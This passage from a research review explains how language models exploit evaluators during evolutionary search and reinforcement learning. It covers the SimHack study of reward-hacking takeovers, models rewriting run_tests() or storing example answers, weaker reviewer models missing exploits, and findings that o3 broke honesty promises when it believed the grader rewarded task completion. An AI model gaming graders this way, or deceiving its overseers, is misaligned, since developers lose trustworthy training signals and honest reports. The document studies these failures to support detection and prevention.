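GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini reviewed all the programs for exploits. It flagged 7.8% of those written by the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex in one condition and 16.6% in another. It flagged none of the roughly 380 programs written by GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which suggests a rate below about 0.8%. The stronger model therefore seems to have exploited the evaluator much more often. However, because the reviewer was the weaker model, it may have missed exploits in both groups.

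Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that reviews improved the stronger model's search, but their results don't clearly support this. Without reviews, the best packing scored 2.63599 in both conditions after they discarded impossible scores. With reviews, the best scores were 2.63599 and 2.63110. The search without reviews may have found its best packing before any exploit became dominant, or the use of lower-ranked parents may have preserved programs that didn't exploit the scoring. Reviews also used tokens, which cut the number of candidates by about a quarter.

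Their main benefit was that the winning program produced a real packing. On this task, rejecting every score above 3 achieved the same result with no extra work, but most tasks have no known maximum score.

A reviewer that misses a few exploits may not be enough for a long search. Suppose 8% of 450 candidates are exploits and the reviewer catches 95% of them. On average, 1.8 exploits get through, and there is about an 84% chance that at least one does. Selection then favours the exploits that the reviewer can't recognise, just as Ofria's copying programs evolved past each new test.

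Yu and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether proposed changes were too specific to the training tasks. They hid from the model the failures that had prompted each change, because a model that saw a real failure could justify almost any edit that addressed it. AlphaEvolve's interface checks the evaluation function for known weaknesses before a run begins. Exploits still appeared, so the mathematicians often started with a short trial, closed the loopholes it revealed and began again.

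### Reinforcement learning as search that remembers

AlphaEvolve stores its discoveries as programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the language model isn't trained on the problem, so on a new problem the model is no more likely than before to repeat an old exploit unless someone shows it the earlier program. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, which makes a successful exploit more likely in later attempts, including on other problems.

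The training method GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same problem. It then calculates how strongly to encourage or discourage each answer:

(reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If one answer out of G earns a high reward and the rest all earn the same low one, the formula gives the successful answer a value of √(G − 1), whatever the size of the reward. That is 3.9 for 16 answers and 7.9 for 64. If all the answers earn the same reward, none of them is reinforced. An exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems where every other answer fails, and very little on problems that the model nearly always solves honestly, because there it earns no more than the honest answers.

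Training can encourage an exploit only after a sampled answer uses it. If one answer in 100,000 uses the exploit and each training step samples 256 answers, the first hit takes 391 steps on average. Suppose, for illustration, that each hit doubles the hit rate and nothing else changes it.

| Hits so far | Hit rate | Average steps to the next hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 391 |
| 4 | 1 in 6,250 | 24 |
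| 8 | 1 in 391 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1 in 24 | 0.1 |

After 16 hits, which take about 780 steps, more than half of all answers use the exploit. Half of those steps are spent waiting for the first hit, while the last eight hits need only about three steps' worth of answers. Someone who checked a hundred answers every 50 steps would probably see nothing unusual until most answers used the exploit. Without learning, 16 hits would take 6,250 steps, and the exploit would still be as rare as it was at the start.

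Sampling more answers per step would reduce the number of steps before the first hit, to about 98 with 1,024 answers per step. In real training, the rate can also fall between hits, as the model learns legitimate solutions that compete with the exploit.

### Predicting the takeover

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured takeovers in 325 training runs, which produced more than 19 million answers to programming problems. The runs used two small Qwen models and two deliberate loopholes. In the first, the instructions said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function, so a model could write its own version that accepted anything. In the second, the reward system also gave full marks to programs that passed only the examples shown in the problem, so a model could store the answers to those examples.

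Takeover here means the first step at which at least half the answers were exploits. A higher initial hit rate did not always bring an earlier takeover. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

More answers per problem could make the takeover happen earlier, as expected from the arithmetic. Starting with easy problems also tended to make it happen earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with exploits the model has already found.

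How well an exploit spreads can matter more than how common it is at first. With the second loophole, models often wrote faulty programs that happened to pass the examples, and only rarely stored the answers outright. Stored answers still came to dominate, because storing them works on any problem that shows examples, while a faulty method for one problem is of little use on the next.

SimHack predicts takeovers without running full training. For each problem, it tracks the probability that an answer will be correct, an exploit or something else. It repeatedly samples simulated answers and adjusts the probabilities for every problem, using patterns learned from a few real runs.

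Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then used it to predict takeovers in a model with 4 billion weights under eight different training set-ups. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model.

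The averages include one set-up where both methods had zero error, probably because none of its runs reached a takeover. Leaving it out raises the errors to 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method, so SimHack is still more accurate. SimHack also helped the researchers choose four problem orders that delayed the takeover by 97% on average, compared with four standard ones. Models trained with the chosen orders also solved slightly more problems honestly before the takeover.

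SimHack can only predict exploits that appear in the earlier runs and that a detector can label. Even then, very rare exploits are hard to predict. Deng and colleagues estimated initial hit rates for the first loophole from 1,024 answers per problem. A sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of including an exploit with a hit rate of one in 100,000.

### From exploits to reward-seeking

Storing answers spreads because it works on many problems. Working out what the grader rewards, and doing that, could spread even further. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. They distinguish this from merely repeating actions that earned rewards, which requires no idea of a grader. The boat that circled in Coast Runners, for example, was only repeating such actions.

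The two are hard to distinguish by their behaviour, and a reward-seeking model behaves like an honest one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Asking the model is unreliable, since it may recognise the question as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and trained them on invented documents about what the grader rewards, with one copy's documents claiming the opposite of the other's. If the copies then behaved differently, their beliefs about the grader must have influenced their behaviour.

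They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
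| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also tended to side with the grader in 14 coding tests of trivial choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set users against developers instead, with no grader involved, the results changed much less during training. This makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

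The trend comes from a single training run and was stronger in some tests than in others. As a side effect, the early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty at length. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one of which other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. Training on one kind of exploit seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

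Together with Deng and colleagues' results, this suggests that a large volume of training can turn lucky finds into something closer to skill. In the example above, the model needed 100,000 tries on average to produce the exploit before training and fewer than two afterwards. The evidence that models become better at finding *new* exploits is weaker. Højmark and colleagues measured whether a model does what it believes the grader rewards, and the model already had that information from the documents.

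Volume also can't amplify an exploit the model never produces. At 256 answers per step, an exploit with a hit rate of one in a trillion would take almost four billion steps to appear once. A language model's earlier training determines which exploits are common enough to find, and GPT-5.2-Codex wrote many that its smaller relative apparently didn't.

Developers would normally correct a model's bad habit by adding training problems on which the habit fails. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new problems too.
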